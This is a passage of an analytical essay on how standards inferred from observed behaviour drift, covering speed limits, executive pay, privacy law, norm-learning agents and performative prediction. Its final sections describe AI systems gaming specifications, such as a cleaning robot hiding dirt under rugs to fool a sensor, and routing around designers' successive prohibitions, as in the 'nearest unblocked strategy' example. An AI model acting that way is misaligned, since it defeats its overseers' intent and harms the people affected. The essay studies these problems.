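In one of the dot studies, Levari and colleagues made blue dots rarer gradually for some participants and abruptly for others, and both groups came to count more shades as blue. At least for dots, people adjusted to what they had recently seen whether the change was gradual or sudden.

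It is less certain how far the effect extends. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) cites research that found the effect in judgements of women's body size but not men's, so people's existing beliefs about a category may matter. It also describes later work by Levari in which the effect shrank or vanished when the experimenter added more extreme examples of the rare category. One explanation is that people judge each case against the range they have recently seen, so a few extreme cases widen that range and make borderline ones look ordinary again. If so, an occasional pass at 20 cm could make 80 cm seem harmless, even if pedestrians condemn the robot that passed so close.

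People sometimes widen their idea of a thing when it is rare, but they can also miss it more often. In visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, observers tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. Feedback seems to matter, because people who are told after each answer whether they were right tend to learn that "no" is usually correct. An inspector who rarely sees a violation might therefore become stricter or stop noticing violations altogether.

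Albrecht and Spektor found the second pattern in a small neural network with a short-term memory. They trained it to sort numbers into two categories and made one category rare halfway through. After that, the network correctly identified only 61% of the numbers in the rare category, but nearly all of those in the common one. It had a single hidden unit and learned from correct labels, so the result is weak evidence about modern language models. Still, it gives designers a reason not to assume that an automated monitor will become more sensitive as violations grow rare, the way people did in Levari's experiments.

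### Speed limits that follow drivers

Laboratory sessions last an hour or so. Some institutions have spent decades setting standards from what people do, and they keep records.

Engineers in the United States have usually begun setting the limit for a particular stretch of road by measuring how fast drivers go in free-flowing traffic. They look for the 85th-percentile speed, which 85% of drivers stay at or below. The 2009 edition of the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, the federal manual on road signs and markings, advised posting a limit within 5 mph of that speed. Supporters argued that most drivers choose a sensible speed for the road, and that a much lower limit turns ordinary drivers into offenders. They also cited David Solomon's 1964 study of rural highways, in which cars travelling near the average speed had the fewest crashes.

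The rule bases the speed limit on how fast people drive, and drivers can then respond to the new limit. Suppose a road has a 35 mph limit and its 85th-percentile speed is 41. Engineers post 40. If drivers are used to going about 6 mph over whatever limit is posted, the 85th-percentile speed in the next survey is 46, and engineers post 45. The limit has risen twice, though the road is the same and no driver has become more willing to exceed the limit. The survey leaves out pedestrians and cyclists, who have the most to lose from faster cars.

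The National Transportation Safety Board examined this practice in *Reducing Speeding-Related Crashes Involving Passenger Vehicles* (2017). It found no strong evidence that the 85th-percentile speed is the safest on every type of road. It also warned that relying on the rule could raise speeds, and therefore the 85th percentile, and that speeds could rise outside the zone as well. The board, which can recommend changes but not order them, asked the Federal Highway Administration, which publishes the manual, to drop the 5 mph advice and to require engineers to weigh factors that had been optional, such as crash history.

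The size of the feedback depends on how much drivers respond to signs, and the evidence suggests that many barely do. In a 1997 study for the Federal Highway Administration, Martin Parker compared speeds before and after limits changed on ordinary roads in 22 states. Changing the limit by 5 mph or more generally moved speeds by less than 1.5 mph. The response seems larger on fast roads. Kara Kockelman and colleagues estimated in 2006 that raising a limit from 55 to 65 mph adds about 3 mph to average speeds.

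With a response of that size, the limit would rise by smaller and smaller amounts and level off. If engineers raise it by 10 mph and drivers speed up by 3, engineers could raise it by another 3 mph after the next survey and 0.9 mph after the following one, for a total approaching about 14 mph. My invented drivers, who always go 6 mph over the limit, would never stop speeding up, but real drivers also respond to curves, lane widths and traffic. The effect the board warns about can happen, but it is probably small on many roads.

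The manual's current edition, published in December 2023, gives the 85th-percentile speed less weight. It tells engineers to consider that speed together with factors such as crash history, land use and the presence of pedestrians, and to review past speed studies for trends. On urban and suburban main roads, it advises against using the measured speed alone. California went further in 2021 with Assembly Bill 43, which let cities keep the existing limit, or in some cases go back to the previous one, even when drivers were going faster. Before then, cities had found it hard to enforce a limit by radar unless a recent speed survey supported it, which pushed some of them to raise limits.

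### Pay that follows other companies' pay

Company boards use a similar method to set their chief executives' pay. They choose a peer group of companies they consider comparable, look up what those companies pay, and set a target such as the median or the 75th percentile. The information is useful because a board that pays far too little may lose its chief executive to a competitor. But each board's decision becomes part of the data that other boards consult.

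Whether this raises median pay depends on the target. For example, five companies might pay their chief executives $8, $9, $10, $11 and $12 million and use one another as peers. If the boards below the median raise pay to the median, the lowest two go up to $10 million, but the median doesn't change. If the boards below the 75th percentile raise pay to that level, the lowest three go up to $11 million, and so does the median. The rise stops there because no company is then below the 75th percentile.

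Pay keeps rising if boards aim for a fixed amount above the median. If each board pays 5% more than last year's median, the median doubles in about 15 years. Pay can also start rising again when a few boards pay above the existing range. If two of the five companies at the end of the earlier example raise pay to $15 million, the 75th percentile rises to $15 million too, and the other three companies raise their pay to match.

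Thomas DiPrete, Gregory Eirich and Matthew Pittinsky studied jumps of this kind in *Compensation Benchmarking, Leapfrogs, and the Surge in Executive Pay* (2010). Each year, a fairly small number of chief executives received raises that put their pay above their peers'. Using data from large American companies, they simulated how executive pay would have changed if those raises had not spread through peer groups. They concluded that this leapfrogging could explain a considerable fraction of the rise in executive pay since the early 1990s. Their estimate depends on how well the simulation reconstructed the comparisons boards were making.

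Boards also choose whom to compare their chief executives with. Michael Faulkender and Jun Yang found in 2010 that companies tended to select highly paid chief executives as peers, even after accounting for similarities such as industry and size. American regulators had begun requiring companies to name their peers in 2006, but in a 2013 follow-up, Faulkender and Yang found that companies still favored highly paid peers and that the practice had grown worse at some companies, including those with weak monitoring by their boards.

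The main counterargument is that chief executives became more valuable. Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier argued in 2008 that pay rose sixfold between 1980 and 2003 because the value of large companies also rose sixfold, which made small differences in talent worth more. Ana Albuquerque and colleagues argued in 2013 that companies choose highly paid peers mostly because their own chief executives are talented. If they are right, much of the rise in pay is a response to the market, and boards use benchmarking to keep up with it.

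Even so, Gabaix and Landier's own model allows for contagion. If a tenth of companies in the model want to pay twice as much as their competitors, the pay of all chief executives doubles. If a tenth want to pay half as much, pay falls by only 9%. The effect is lopsided because competitors have to match a high offer to keep their executives, but not a low one. Economists still dispute how much of the rise comes from benchmarking, but those who favour a market explanation also accept that a minority of high payers can raise the pay of all chief executives.

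### Privacy expectations that did not follow the law

American constitutional law seems to contain another loop. Since *Katz v. United States* in 1967, courts have asked whether police surveillance violates an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. If people come to expect whatever the police are allowed to do, more surveillance would lower their expectations of privacy, which would then permit more surveillance. The law professor Anthony Amsterdam pointed out in 1974 that the government could then shrink privacy just by announcing on television that it was watching everyone. Judges and scholars repeated this worry for decades without testing whether expectations change this way.

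Matthew Kugler and Lior Strahilevitz tested whether a court ruling changes how much privacy people expect in *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity* (2017). In June 2014 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Riley v. California* that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. Kugler and Strahilevitz surveyed nationally representative samples of Americans in four waves, before and after the decision. Expectations of privacy in phones rose somewhat soon after the ruling, but the increase had disappeared by the later waves, though the ruling still stood.

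This is good evidence that a prominent legal decision doesn't always have a lasting effect on what people expect. It is weaker evidence about erosion, because the ruling gave people more protection, and they might adjust differently to losing privacy, particularly if they lost it gradually. The decision was also a single event, and most people never see the police search a phone, so they had almost no new conduct to learn from. Regularly seeing officers search phones over many years might have changed expectations more than news of one ruling did.

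### Why pay and speed limits can drift

The cases differ most clearly in what happens to each new act. When a driver speeds up or a board grants a raise, the next survey records it and someone uses the result to set a standard. In the privacy case, officials changed the rule, but this had no lasting effect on people's expectations, so the loop failed at its first step. People evidently had other grounds for their views on phone searches, perhaps their own sense of how much a phone reveals.

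Drivers and chief executives also mostly benefit from movement in one direction. A driver saves time by going faster, and few executives ask for less than their peers get. The average person answering a survey about phone searches gains nothing by expecting slightly less privacy than they did last year. The three cases differ in many other ways too, so comparing them can't show how much each difference matters.

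The standards can move even when people notice the small steps. Engineers have the old speed surveys and boards know what they paid last year, but the method tells them to start from the latest figures. The doubtful laboratory evidence on gradual change therefore matters less for the robots in the first town than it might seem. Their limit would move even if every robot could measure the missing 2 cm exactly, as long as each took its predecessor's distance as the standard. The road gives drivers a reason to slow down whatever the sign says, but a robot that learns only from other robots has no comparable reason to keep its distance.

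## When does a standard inferred from behaviour keep moving, and when does it settle?

How far the robots' limit falls depends on whom each robot watches and how it calculates a limit from what it sees. In the first town, each robot watched one predecessor and copied its distance. Other learners watch more agents, remember further back or reason about rules, and some of these differences determine whether the limit ever stops moving.

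### From conduct to a rule

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built agents that infer norms more carefully than the robots do. The agents live in a simulated orchard beside a river and earn reward by eating apples. The apples regrow more slowly as the river gets dirtier, so somebody has to clean it. A learner starts with 68 candidate norms, such as a ban on taking apples from another agent's territory, or a cleaner's duty to clean the river once it is more than 30% dirty.

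The learner sees everything the other agents do, but nobody explains or punishes anything. It keeps a probability for each candidate norm and updates it by Bayes' rule, so a norm becomes more probable when the others act as they would if that norm were in force. For example, an agent gives up reward if it walks around a neighbour's apples when the shorter path goes through them, which is evidence that a norm forbids going through them.

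The learner predicts what other agents would do under each norm by assuming that they pursue their own reward, obey a shared set of norms and know for certain what those norms are. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that the last assumption may be wrong, since the other agents may also be guessing. They accept the simplification because without it each agent would have to infer what all the others believe.

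Boundary-pushing agents break this assumption. Suppose a delivery robot is trying to infer whether the rule is "leave 100 cm" or "leave 98 cm". It expects 10% of passes to be at 98 cm under the first rule and 50% under the second, with all other passes at 100 cm. Each pass it sees at 98 cm then multiplies the odds of the looser rule by 5, and each pass at 100 cm multiplies them by 5/9. If the robot starts with even odds and sees four passes in a row at 98 cm, it will think the looser rule is 625 times as likely as the stricter one. If it knew that other robots subtract 2 cm from whatever limit they infer, it would add the 2 cm back and conclude that the limit was still 100 cm.

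In the first experiment, a learner watched three experienced agents who practised five norms, and picked up most of them within 300 steps. By the end it had found 83% of the norms in force, but only 32% of the norms it believed in were real. Some of the false ones overlapped with real ones, such as the same rule with a different threshold for dirt. Others were accidental. The cleaner kept the river fairly clean, so nobody ever moved around while it was more than 55% dirty, and the learner concluded that moving then was forbidden. The learner also missed a real norm. Farmers had a duty to pay their cleaner in apples but often couldn't catch up with the cleaner to do it, and the learner never became confident that the duty existed.

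A learner can infer a norm from agents that follow none. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, score a candidate norm by how much better it fits the observed behaviour than it fits random behaviour. They measure violation by counting how many moments they would have to delete for the rest to comply. They argue that this method can produce a useful description of an agent that follows no norms and only maximises a reward. For the same reason, a learner could infer a 60 cm rule from robots that pass at that distance only because it is quick.

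Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also ran groups of three learners with no established norms to copy. Each agent tried out norms at random, favouring the more probable ones, and the others took its compliance as evidence for those norms. At first only some agents believed in a given norm, and later all of them did, without any punishment. Many of the norms they settled on had no useful function.

Useless norms can survive because these agents don't consider whether a norm does any good when they decide whether to follow it. An agent that breaks a norm loses an amount equal to the penalty for the violation times the probability that the norm is real. Once it is fairly confident in a norm, it complies, and its compliance makes the others more confident. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that a high enough penalty will keep any norm stable once agents believe in it strongly enough. A high penalty would therefore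 keep the delivery robots at 100 cm, but if designers introduced it after the drift, it would hold them just as firmly at 50 cm.

In another experiment, new agents with weak beliefs replaced old ones. A ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the duties faded even when they lived for 600. A newcomer had only one other agent in its role to learn a duty from, and agents often dropped a duty halfway through because they resampled which norms to follow every ten steps. So a group can lose a norm because newcomers see too little of it. None of these agents deliberately went a little past an inferred limit, so the experiments don't show what happens when agents do this.

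### Five versions of the robot town

The examples below use invented numbers. Every robot passes 2 cm closer than the limit it has inferred, and *s* is how many centimetres the inferred limit has fallen below the original 100. Unless stated otherwise, learners average what the previous generation did.

If the previous generation consists entirely of robots, they all passed at 2 cm less than their own limit:

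new *s* = *s* + 2

After *n* generations *s* is 2*n*, so the limit is 60 cm after 20 generations and zero after 50.

Now suppose that robots make up a quarter of the pool and the rest are people who always leave 100 cm. The people's passes fall short by nothing and the robots' by *s* + 2:

new *s* = 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × (*s* + 2) = 0.25*s* + 0.5

Starting from zero, *s* goes to 0.5, then 0.63, then 0.66. Setting the new value equal to the old one gives 0.75*s* = 0.5, so *s* settles at about 0.67 and the limit near 99.3 cm. The robots keep pushing in every generation, but averaging removes most of each push.

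This result depends on people holding to 100 cm. If they get used to the robots and pass at whatever the current limit is, their passes fall short by *s* as well:

new *s* = 0.75*s* + 0.25 × (*s* + 2) = *s* + 0.5

The limit now falls by half a centimetre every generation and never settles, although robots are still only a quarter of the pool and push no harder than before. If people adapt only partly, the limit does settle, but it can settle far below the original. It settles about 7 cm below when people follow 90% of the fall, and about 67 cm below, at 33 cm, when they follow 99%.

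A learner with a longer memory behaves differently. Suppose it averages every pass on record, starting with 1,000 human passes at 100 cm, and one robot pass joins the record at each step. Each new pass is 2 cm below the current average, so it lowers the average by 2 cm divided by the number of passes then on record. The first robot lowers it by 2/1,001 cm, the second by 2/1,002, and so on. After *t* steps, these add up to almost exactly

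*s* = 2 ln((1,000 + *t*)/1,000)

The limit has moved about 1.4 cm after 1,000 steps and 9.2 cm after 99,000, when human passes make up only 1% of the record. The shift grows logarithmically, without bound, so the limit never settles, but it would take about 485 billion robot passes for the limit to reach 60 cm.

The protection comes from keeping the old passes. If the learner averages only the latest 1,000, the limit soon starts falling at a steady rate. A typical pass in that window happened about 500 passes ago, and the newest is 2 cm below the average, so the limit must be falling by about 2 cm every 500 passes. At that rate, it would reach zero after roughly 25,000 passes.

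In the last version, the learner gives the original norm a fixed weight of 0.1 and the latest robots the other 0.9:

new *s* = 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × (*s* + 2) = 0.9*s* + 1.8

Setting the new value equal to the old gives 0.1*s* = 1.8, so *s* is 18 and the limit settles at 82 cm. A weight this small lets the limit fall nine times as far as a single push before it stops. A weight of 0.01 would in theory stop it after 198 cm, but the limit starts at 100 cm, so it would reach zero first.

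Apart from the learner that keeps old passes, these examples all follow one equation:

new *s* = *ks* + *c*

Each generation inherits a share *k* of the existing shift in the limit and adds a further shift *c*. If *k* is less than 1, the limit settles after moving by *c*/(1 − *k*) in total. If *k* is exactly 1, the limit moves by *c* every generation and never settles. The speed limit that levelled off about 14 mph higher fits the same equation, with drivers passing on 0.3 of each rise (*k* = 0.3).

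If *k* is greater than 1, the fall speeds up. This happens when all the agents are robots and each adds a tenth of the existing shift to its usual 2 cm, perhaps because it expects the trend to continue. The limit would then reach zero in the nineteenth generation.

The size of the push affects *c* but not *k*. Halving the push halves the distance a limit moves before it settles, but when *k* is 1, smaller pushes only make the drift slower and probably harder to notice.

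### Mean, median, percentile or closest pass

So far the learners have all used an average, but an average is a poor estimate of a limit. If people usually leave about 130 cm of space when passing and consider anything over 100 cm acceptable, a robot that takes the average as its limit will reject about half of what people do. A learner therefore has a good reason to look at the closer passes, but boundary-pushing agents produce those.

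The next table compares four estimators when robots make a quarter of the passes in the pool and people always leave 100 cm. The percentile estimator picks the distance that 85% of passes equal or exceed, much as road engineers do with drivers' speeds.

| How the learner estimates the limit | Result with a quarter robots | Share of robots needed for steady drift |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Settles at 99.3 cm | All of them |
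| Median | Stays at 100 cm | More than half |
| 85th percentile | Falls 2 cm a generation | More than 15% |
| Closest unpunished pass | Falls 2 cm a generation | A single robot |

The mean moves a little with any number of robots, but it always settles eventually if some people hold to 100 cm. The median stays at 100 cm until the robots are a majority, and then it moves exactly as they do. The Bayesian robot choosing between two rules also has a tipping point, which is about 27% of passes at 98 cm with those invented probabilities. It becomes increasingly confident in the 100 cm rule below that share and in the looser rule above it. Real passing distances vary, which would make these tipping points less sharp.

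The closest unpunished pass is the most fragile estimator. It can fall even with no robots present, because a learner that watches for longer is likely to see a closer pass. If people's distances follow a bell curve around 130 cm with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the closest of 20 passes will be at about 111 cm on average, and the closest of 1,000 at about 98 cm. A long memory doesn't help, because new passes can lower the record but never raise it.

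Punishment protects this estimator only if it is almost certain to follow each robot pass. Suppose pedestrians complain about nine out of ten robot passes and learners ignore every pass that drew a complaint. If robots make 20 passes, there is still an 88% chance that at least one drew no complaint, and one is enough to move the limit. The same complaints almost completely protect a learner that uses the mean in the mixed pool. Its limit settles less than 0.1 cm below 100 cm, because only about 3% of the passes it still counts come from robots.

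When every pass comes from a robot, ignoring the passes that drew complaints doesn't help, because the few that remain are also 2 cm too close. The learner would have to treat the complaints themselves as evidence that the limit is higher.

### When repeated re-estimation converges

Machine-learning researchers study the same loop in a more general form. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses models that change what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges more interest, which makes default more likely. The bank then refits its model to data from borrowers the old model affected. The paper calls a model performatively stable if refitting it to the data that results from using it gives the same model.

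They write θ for the model and D(θ) for the data that appear once it is in use. At each round, the learner chooses the model with the lowest average loss on the data that the last model produced. Whether this converges depends on three numbers:

- ε measures how strongly the world reacts. If the model changes by one unit, the data move by at most ε units.
- β measures how strongly a change in the data can pull on the fitted model.
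- γ measures how sharply the loss rises on either side of the best fit, and so how firmly the data hold the model in place.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that if two models differ by some amount, the models refitted to their data differ by at most εβ/γ times that amount. Repeated refitting therefore converges to a single stable model whenever

εβ/γ < 1

For the standard to settle, a change in the model has to come back through the data as a smaller change in the next model. When the loss is the squared error, the best fit is the mean and β equals γ, so the condition is ε < 1. For the robots that average the latest generation, ε equals *k*. One of Perdomo and colleagues' counterexamples has the same form as the all-robot town, with outcomes always at 1 + εθ. When ε is 1, the estimate rises by one every round and no stable model exists.

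They also proved that when the possible models lie in a bounded range, a stable one exists under fairly mild conditions. That model can still be a bad one. In the all-robot town, the distance can't go below zero, so the stable limit is zero, with robots brushing against people.

A system that fails the condition won't necessarily drift. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, says only that convergence is no longer guaranteed. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 when the model predicts at least a half and 1 when it predicts less, so repeated refitting makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 indefinitely. But the condition can't be loosened in general without other assumptions. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) found the same cut-off for learners that adjust a model gradually instead of refitting it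 completely.

*Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) studies what happens when a share α of the data doesn't react to the model. The convergence condition then becomes (1 − α)εβ/γ < 1, so refitting can converge even when the rest of the data react strongly. People who keep to 100 cm are this kind of share, with α at 0.75, and so is the fixed weight on the original norm, with α at 0.1. People who adapt to the robots don't count towards α, because their behaviour reacts to the model.

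The unreactive share can also change for reasons unrelated to the model. In Lee and Zrnic's simulation of credit scoring, a large outside share helped when it stayed fixed, but made things worse when it changed at random every round, because the stable model kept moving. So if people in the robot town start walking closer together for a reason unrelated to the robots, the robots' limit will move too.

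In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) let the learner reuse data from earlier rounds. In a related set-up, averaging the last two rounds raised the cut-off from 1 to about 1.155. They also proved that reusing old data doesn't change which models are stable, so it can help a learner reach a stable point but can't create one. This fits the robot that averages every pass on record, whose limit falls more and more slowly but never settles.

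The biggest change is a result that holds however people react. The earlier proofs assume that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data, which is often false in practice. For example, schools may give extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off, so a tiny change in the prediction can change whether a student gets help. In such cases a single stable model may not exist, and even when one does, finding it can be computationally very hard.

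Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, got around this by letting the learner switch at random among several models. They start with any "no-regret" method, one whose long-run average loss is no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. If the learner picks at random from all the models this method has used, the mixture becomes stable however people respond. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), they showed how to find a stable mixture while deploying far fewer models. Averaging the models in that mixture gives a single stable model when εβ/γ is below 1 or exactly 1.

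A stable mixture is a weaker result than it sounds, at least for norms. The robot that averages every pass on record misses each new pass by 2 cm, so its average squared error is 4 cm². No single limit chosen in hindsight would do better in the long run, because the passes spread out as the limit falls and their variance approaches 4 cm². The mixture of all the robot's past limits therefore approaches stability while the limit itself keeps falling.

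Stability in this theory also means only that the learner's estimate fits the data that result from using it. The 82 cm limit is stable because it is the weighted average of the original 100 cm (weight 0.1) and the robots' passes at 80 cm (weight 0.9), but pedestrians may still have wanted 100 cm.

### What keeps a limit moving

A limit keeps moving at a steady rate only if most pushes point the same way. The robots' pushes do, because only a closer pass saves time. If each robot in the original chain were equally likely to err by 2 cm in either direction, the limit would typically be about 9 cm from where it started after 20 generations, instead of 40 cm. If each learner averaged 25 such robots, the limit would typically be less than 2 cm from its start. Because nothing pulls it back, it would still wander, but slowly and in no particular direction.

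For the limit to keep drifting, sanctions must also be weak or move along with it. Suppose pedestrians always complain when a robot comes closer than 70 cm, and a complaint delays the robot by more time than it saved by passing so close. The drift then stops at about 70 cm. But if people complain only when a pass is at least 5 cm closer than they are used to, they never complain about a 2 cm push, and the distance at which they would complain falls along with the limit. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left sanctions out of their experiments, but they point out that a sanction can both show that a norm exists and give agents a reason to follow it. A sanction that depends on recent conduct doesn't show that the original norm exists or give agents a reason to follow it.

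For the standard to keep moving, recent acts must also replace old ones in the pool instead of being added to them. A learner that gives more weight to recent conduct, as a sensible learner would in a changing world, gradually replaces its pool even if nobody deletes the old records. Designers therefore face a trade-off, because this weighting lets a robot keep up with a norm people have really changed but also lets it follow other robots.

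Finally, the standard keeps moving only if it has no anchor, or one too weak to matter. The anchor can be a written rule, a set of original records or people who don't change their behaviour, as long as it has a fixed weight in the estimate. It also has to suit the estimator. People who always left 100 cm of space stopped the drift when learners used the mean, but made no difference to a robot that looked only for the closest pass nobody had punished.

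## Why would the steps all point the same way?

A limit drifts steadily only if agents mostly err in one direction, as the robots in the first town did because passing closer saved time. An agent that searches for the best option it is allowed will often make such one-sided errors. AI safety researchers found the reason while working on a different problem.

### Going round a prohibition

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes what tends to happen when designers ban one thing an AI does. The AI ranks its options, and option X comes out on top. The designers dislike X, so they add a penalty that lowers the score of everything they have classed as X. The AI then takes the best remaining option, which is often one that closely resembles X but doesn't trigger the penalty, because whatever made X score well probably makes similar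 options score well too.

Yudkowsky's example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Its designers make it more capable, and it starts planning to give people heroin, so they subtract 100 points from any outcome in which it does that. When it gets slightly smarter, it plans to use cocaine instead. After the designers ban the known drugs, it considers inventing a new one. They ban it from forcing any psychoactive drug on anyone, and it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay people to do it, then to run advertisements so that people take heroin voluntarily. After one more ban, it goes back to helping with the garbage. By the time it thinks of altering people's brains to produce their own opiates, nobody can edit it any more.

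In symbols, the AI begins round *i* with a utility function *U*ᵢ, whose best attainable option *X*ᵢ is bad. The designers subtract a penalty:

*U*ᵢ₊₁ = *U*ᵢ − *P*ᵢ

The new best option looks acceptable until the AI can consider more options. The best of the larger set, *X*ᵢ₊₁, then closely resembles *X*ᵢ but falls just outside *P*ᵢ. A patch can therefore seem to have worked until the AI improves.

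Yudkowsky expected this pattern under three conditions.

- The AI chooses actions by their consequences, or runs some other search in which a neighbour of the blocked option can meet the same criterion.
- The domain is rich, meaning too complicated for designers to be sure they have described every relevant neighbour. Tic-tac-toe isn't rich. If designers forbid the centre square, they can check that no other square does the same job.
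- The designers can't specify completely what they value. Chess is too complicated for people to identify every winning move, but a chess program doesn't need endless patches, because the rules say exactly what counts as a win.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a world too small to meet the condition about richness. A simulated cleaning robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty, and earns reward when a sensor reads a cell as clean. Trained on that reward alone, the robot put rugs over dirt and delivered none to the bin. The robot can fool the sensor in only two ways, by covering dirt or by picking it up and never delivering it. Osei penalised both and proved that the total penalty count equals the gap between what the sensor reports and what the robot has disposed of. After training with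 the penalty and some demonstrations of honest cleaning, the robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces. Osei reports that it finished the run still holding a third piece, so the penalty hadn't removed every bad act. But the robot had no other tricks left to find, which nobody could guarantee on a pavement.

### Acting at the limit

Suppose a delivery robot has inferred that it should pass pedestrians no closer than 100 cm, and it treats this learned norm as a prohibition. Each centimetre closer saves it 0.1 seconds of detour, so it will pass at exactly 100 cm. An optimiser has no reason to leave the extra margin that people mostly leave.

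That can already mislead a learner. Suppose people usually leave 130 cm when passing and treat 100 cm as the limit, and a new robot estimates the limit by subtracting 30 cm from the typical passing distance. If most of the passes it observes are by robots that leave exactly 100 cm, it will infer a limit of 70 cm, even though no robot has broken the norm.

Some passes will also cross the limit by mistake, because each robot has to estimate where the limit is. These errors should fall equally on both sides of the limit, unless the robot can choose among its estimates. Suppose it has three estimates from three streets, each typically off by 2 cm, and it uses whichever allows the quickest route. The lowest of the three will be about 1.7 cm too low on average. By choosing the quickest route, the robot selects the error that favours it, even though it hasn't tried to misread the norm.

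A robot may also cross the limit because the expected punishment is small. Suppose a complaint stops the robot for 20 seconds, and the chance of a complaint is *x*²/800 when it passes *x* centimetres inside the limit. Its expected saving in seconds is

0.1*x* − 20 × *x*²/800 = 0.1*x* − *x*²/40

This is largest at *x* = 2, where the slope, 0.1 − *x*/20, is zero. The robot passes 2 cm inside the limit and draws roughly one complaint per 200 passes.

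Doubling the delay to 40 seconds halves the push to 1 cm. No finite delay removes it altogether, because the first small step over the limit carries almost no risk of a complaint. The robot would stay at 100 cm only if it expected even that step to lose more time than it saved. For example, if every centimetre added a full percentage point to the chance of a complaint, then with the original 20-second delay the robot would expect to lose 0.2 seconds per centimetre and gain only 0.1.

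So far this explains only one push. If every robot kept measuring *x* from 100 cm, they would all pass at 98 cm and the distance would stop shrinking. The drift starts when the next robot infers a limit of 98 cm from those passes and measures *x* from there.

That step has no counterpart in Yudkowsky's story. His designers watch the AI and add prohibitions, so the forbidden area only grows, and the AI needs new abilities to get past each ban. In the robot town nobody changes the rule. Passes near the limit become evidence that the limit lies further out, so the next robot treats a larger area as allowed. This happens even though the twenty-fifth robot is no cleverer than the first. A pass at 96 cm also looks much like a pass at 98, whereas a plan to use cocaine instead of heroin is easy to recognise as new.

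### Passing faster instead of closer

The two problems can also combine. Suppose the council notices the shrinking distances, requires every robot to leave 100 cm, and fines violations so heavily that passing closer is no longer worthwhile. The rule doesn't limit speed. If going round a pedestrian takes 10 metres of travel, speeding up from 1 to 1.5 metres per second saves 3.3 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for passing 2 cm closer.

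The fast pass is the nearest unblocked strategy here. Later robots see others pass people at 1.5 metres per second without a complaint, infer that this is the normal speed near people, and go at 1.6. Speed then drifts as distance did. The council's log records every robot at 100 cm, but pedestrians may well be more frightened than before the rule.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result of this kind. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, and resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. A robot maximises a score that covers only some of these attributes. If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the score ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could still raise its score by trading a little of that attribute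 for more of one in the score.

The model's example is a recommendation system that people value for its ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of its content and the well-being of the community. The designers score it only on revenue and engagement quality. Overall value rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly, as the system takes resources from diversity and well-being. The same thing happens whichever two of the four attributes the designers put in the score.

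The theorem assumes that the score is optimised completely and that nothing else protects what the score omits. Real delivery robots have motors with a top speed, and they may learn from how fast people walk. So the result is a better guide to the direction of the sideways move than to its size.

The council could add speed to the rule, but it would then have to consider noise, sudden braking and robots that come up from behind. Even listing every attribute might not be enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), which extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's framework, finds conditions under which an agent that cares about all the same attributes as people can still do catastrophic harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell were more hopeful about revising the score. In their model, a person who updates it regularly as the world changes can benefit from the robot, even under pessimistic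 assumptions about how it behaves between updates.

### Learning the point behind a prohibition

People don't usually need a separate rule for each case, and in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a way for AI to manage without one too. In his example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, so its designers forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and they forbid that. The same happens with red vases, then mauve-turquoise ones. Armstrong suggested giving the robot the whole list of prohibitions and having it learn their purpose, which is presumably to stop it from breaking vases.

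Armstrong hoped this would work across very different cases. An AI given rules against vacuuming the cat, bleaching paintings and obeying drunk people might infer that it shouldn't imprison small children. He didn't know whether a set of examples could be rich enough to imply the other restrictions people want, or whether the AI would instead learn to manipulate the person giving the examples.

One commenter argued for optimism because neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that this helps only when the bad interpretation is the more complicated one. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" is simpler than any description of what they were trying to encourage.

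A third objection was that the vase problem is artificial. When a grandfather shouts at a child for breaking a white vase, the child doesn't conclude that blue ones are fine to break, and a human-level AI shouldn't either. The reply was that the patches were meant to be illustrative, not realistic. That is fair, but it concedes part of the objection, because much of the story's force comes from how stupid the patches are.

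Another reader pointed to Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that designed fleets for a naval wargame in the early 1980s. The rules made each fleet keep some tonnage out of battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko's fleets used warships as tenders, which then swapped places with damaged ships at the front. The organisers changed the rules to slow the swap. By Lenat's account, the changes created more loopholes than they closed, including one that let a fleet sink its own damaged ships so that they wouldn't slow it down.

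Armstrong later wrote in the same discussion that this was an old post he didn't "really agree with any more". The remark was general enough that somebody asked which ideas he had dropped, so it doesn't count against any particular one. But citing the proposal as his settled view would be a mistake.

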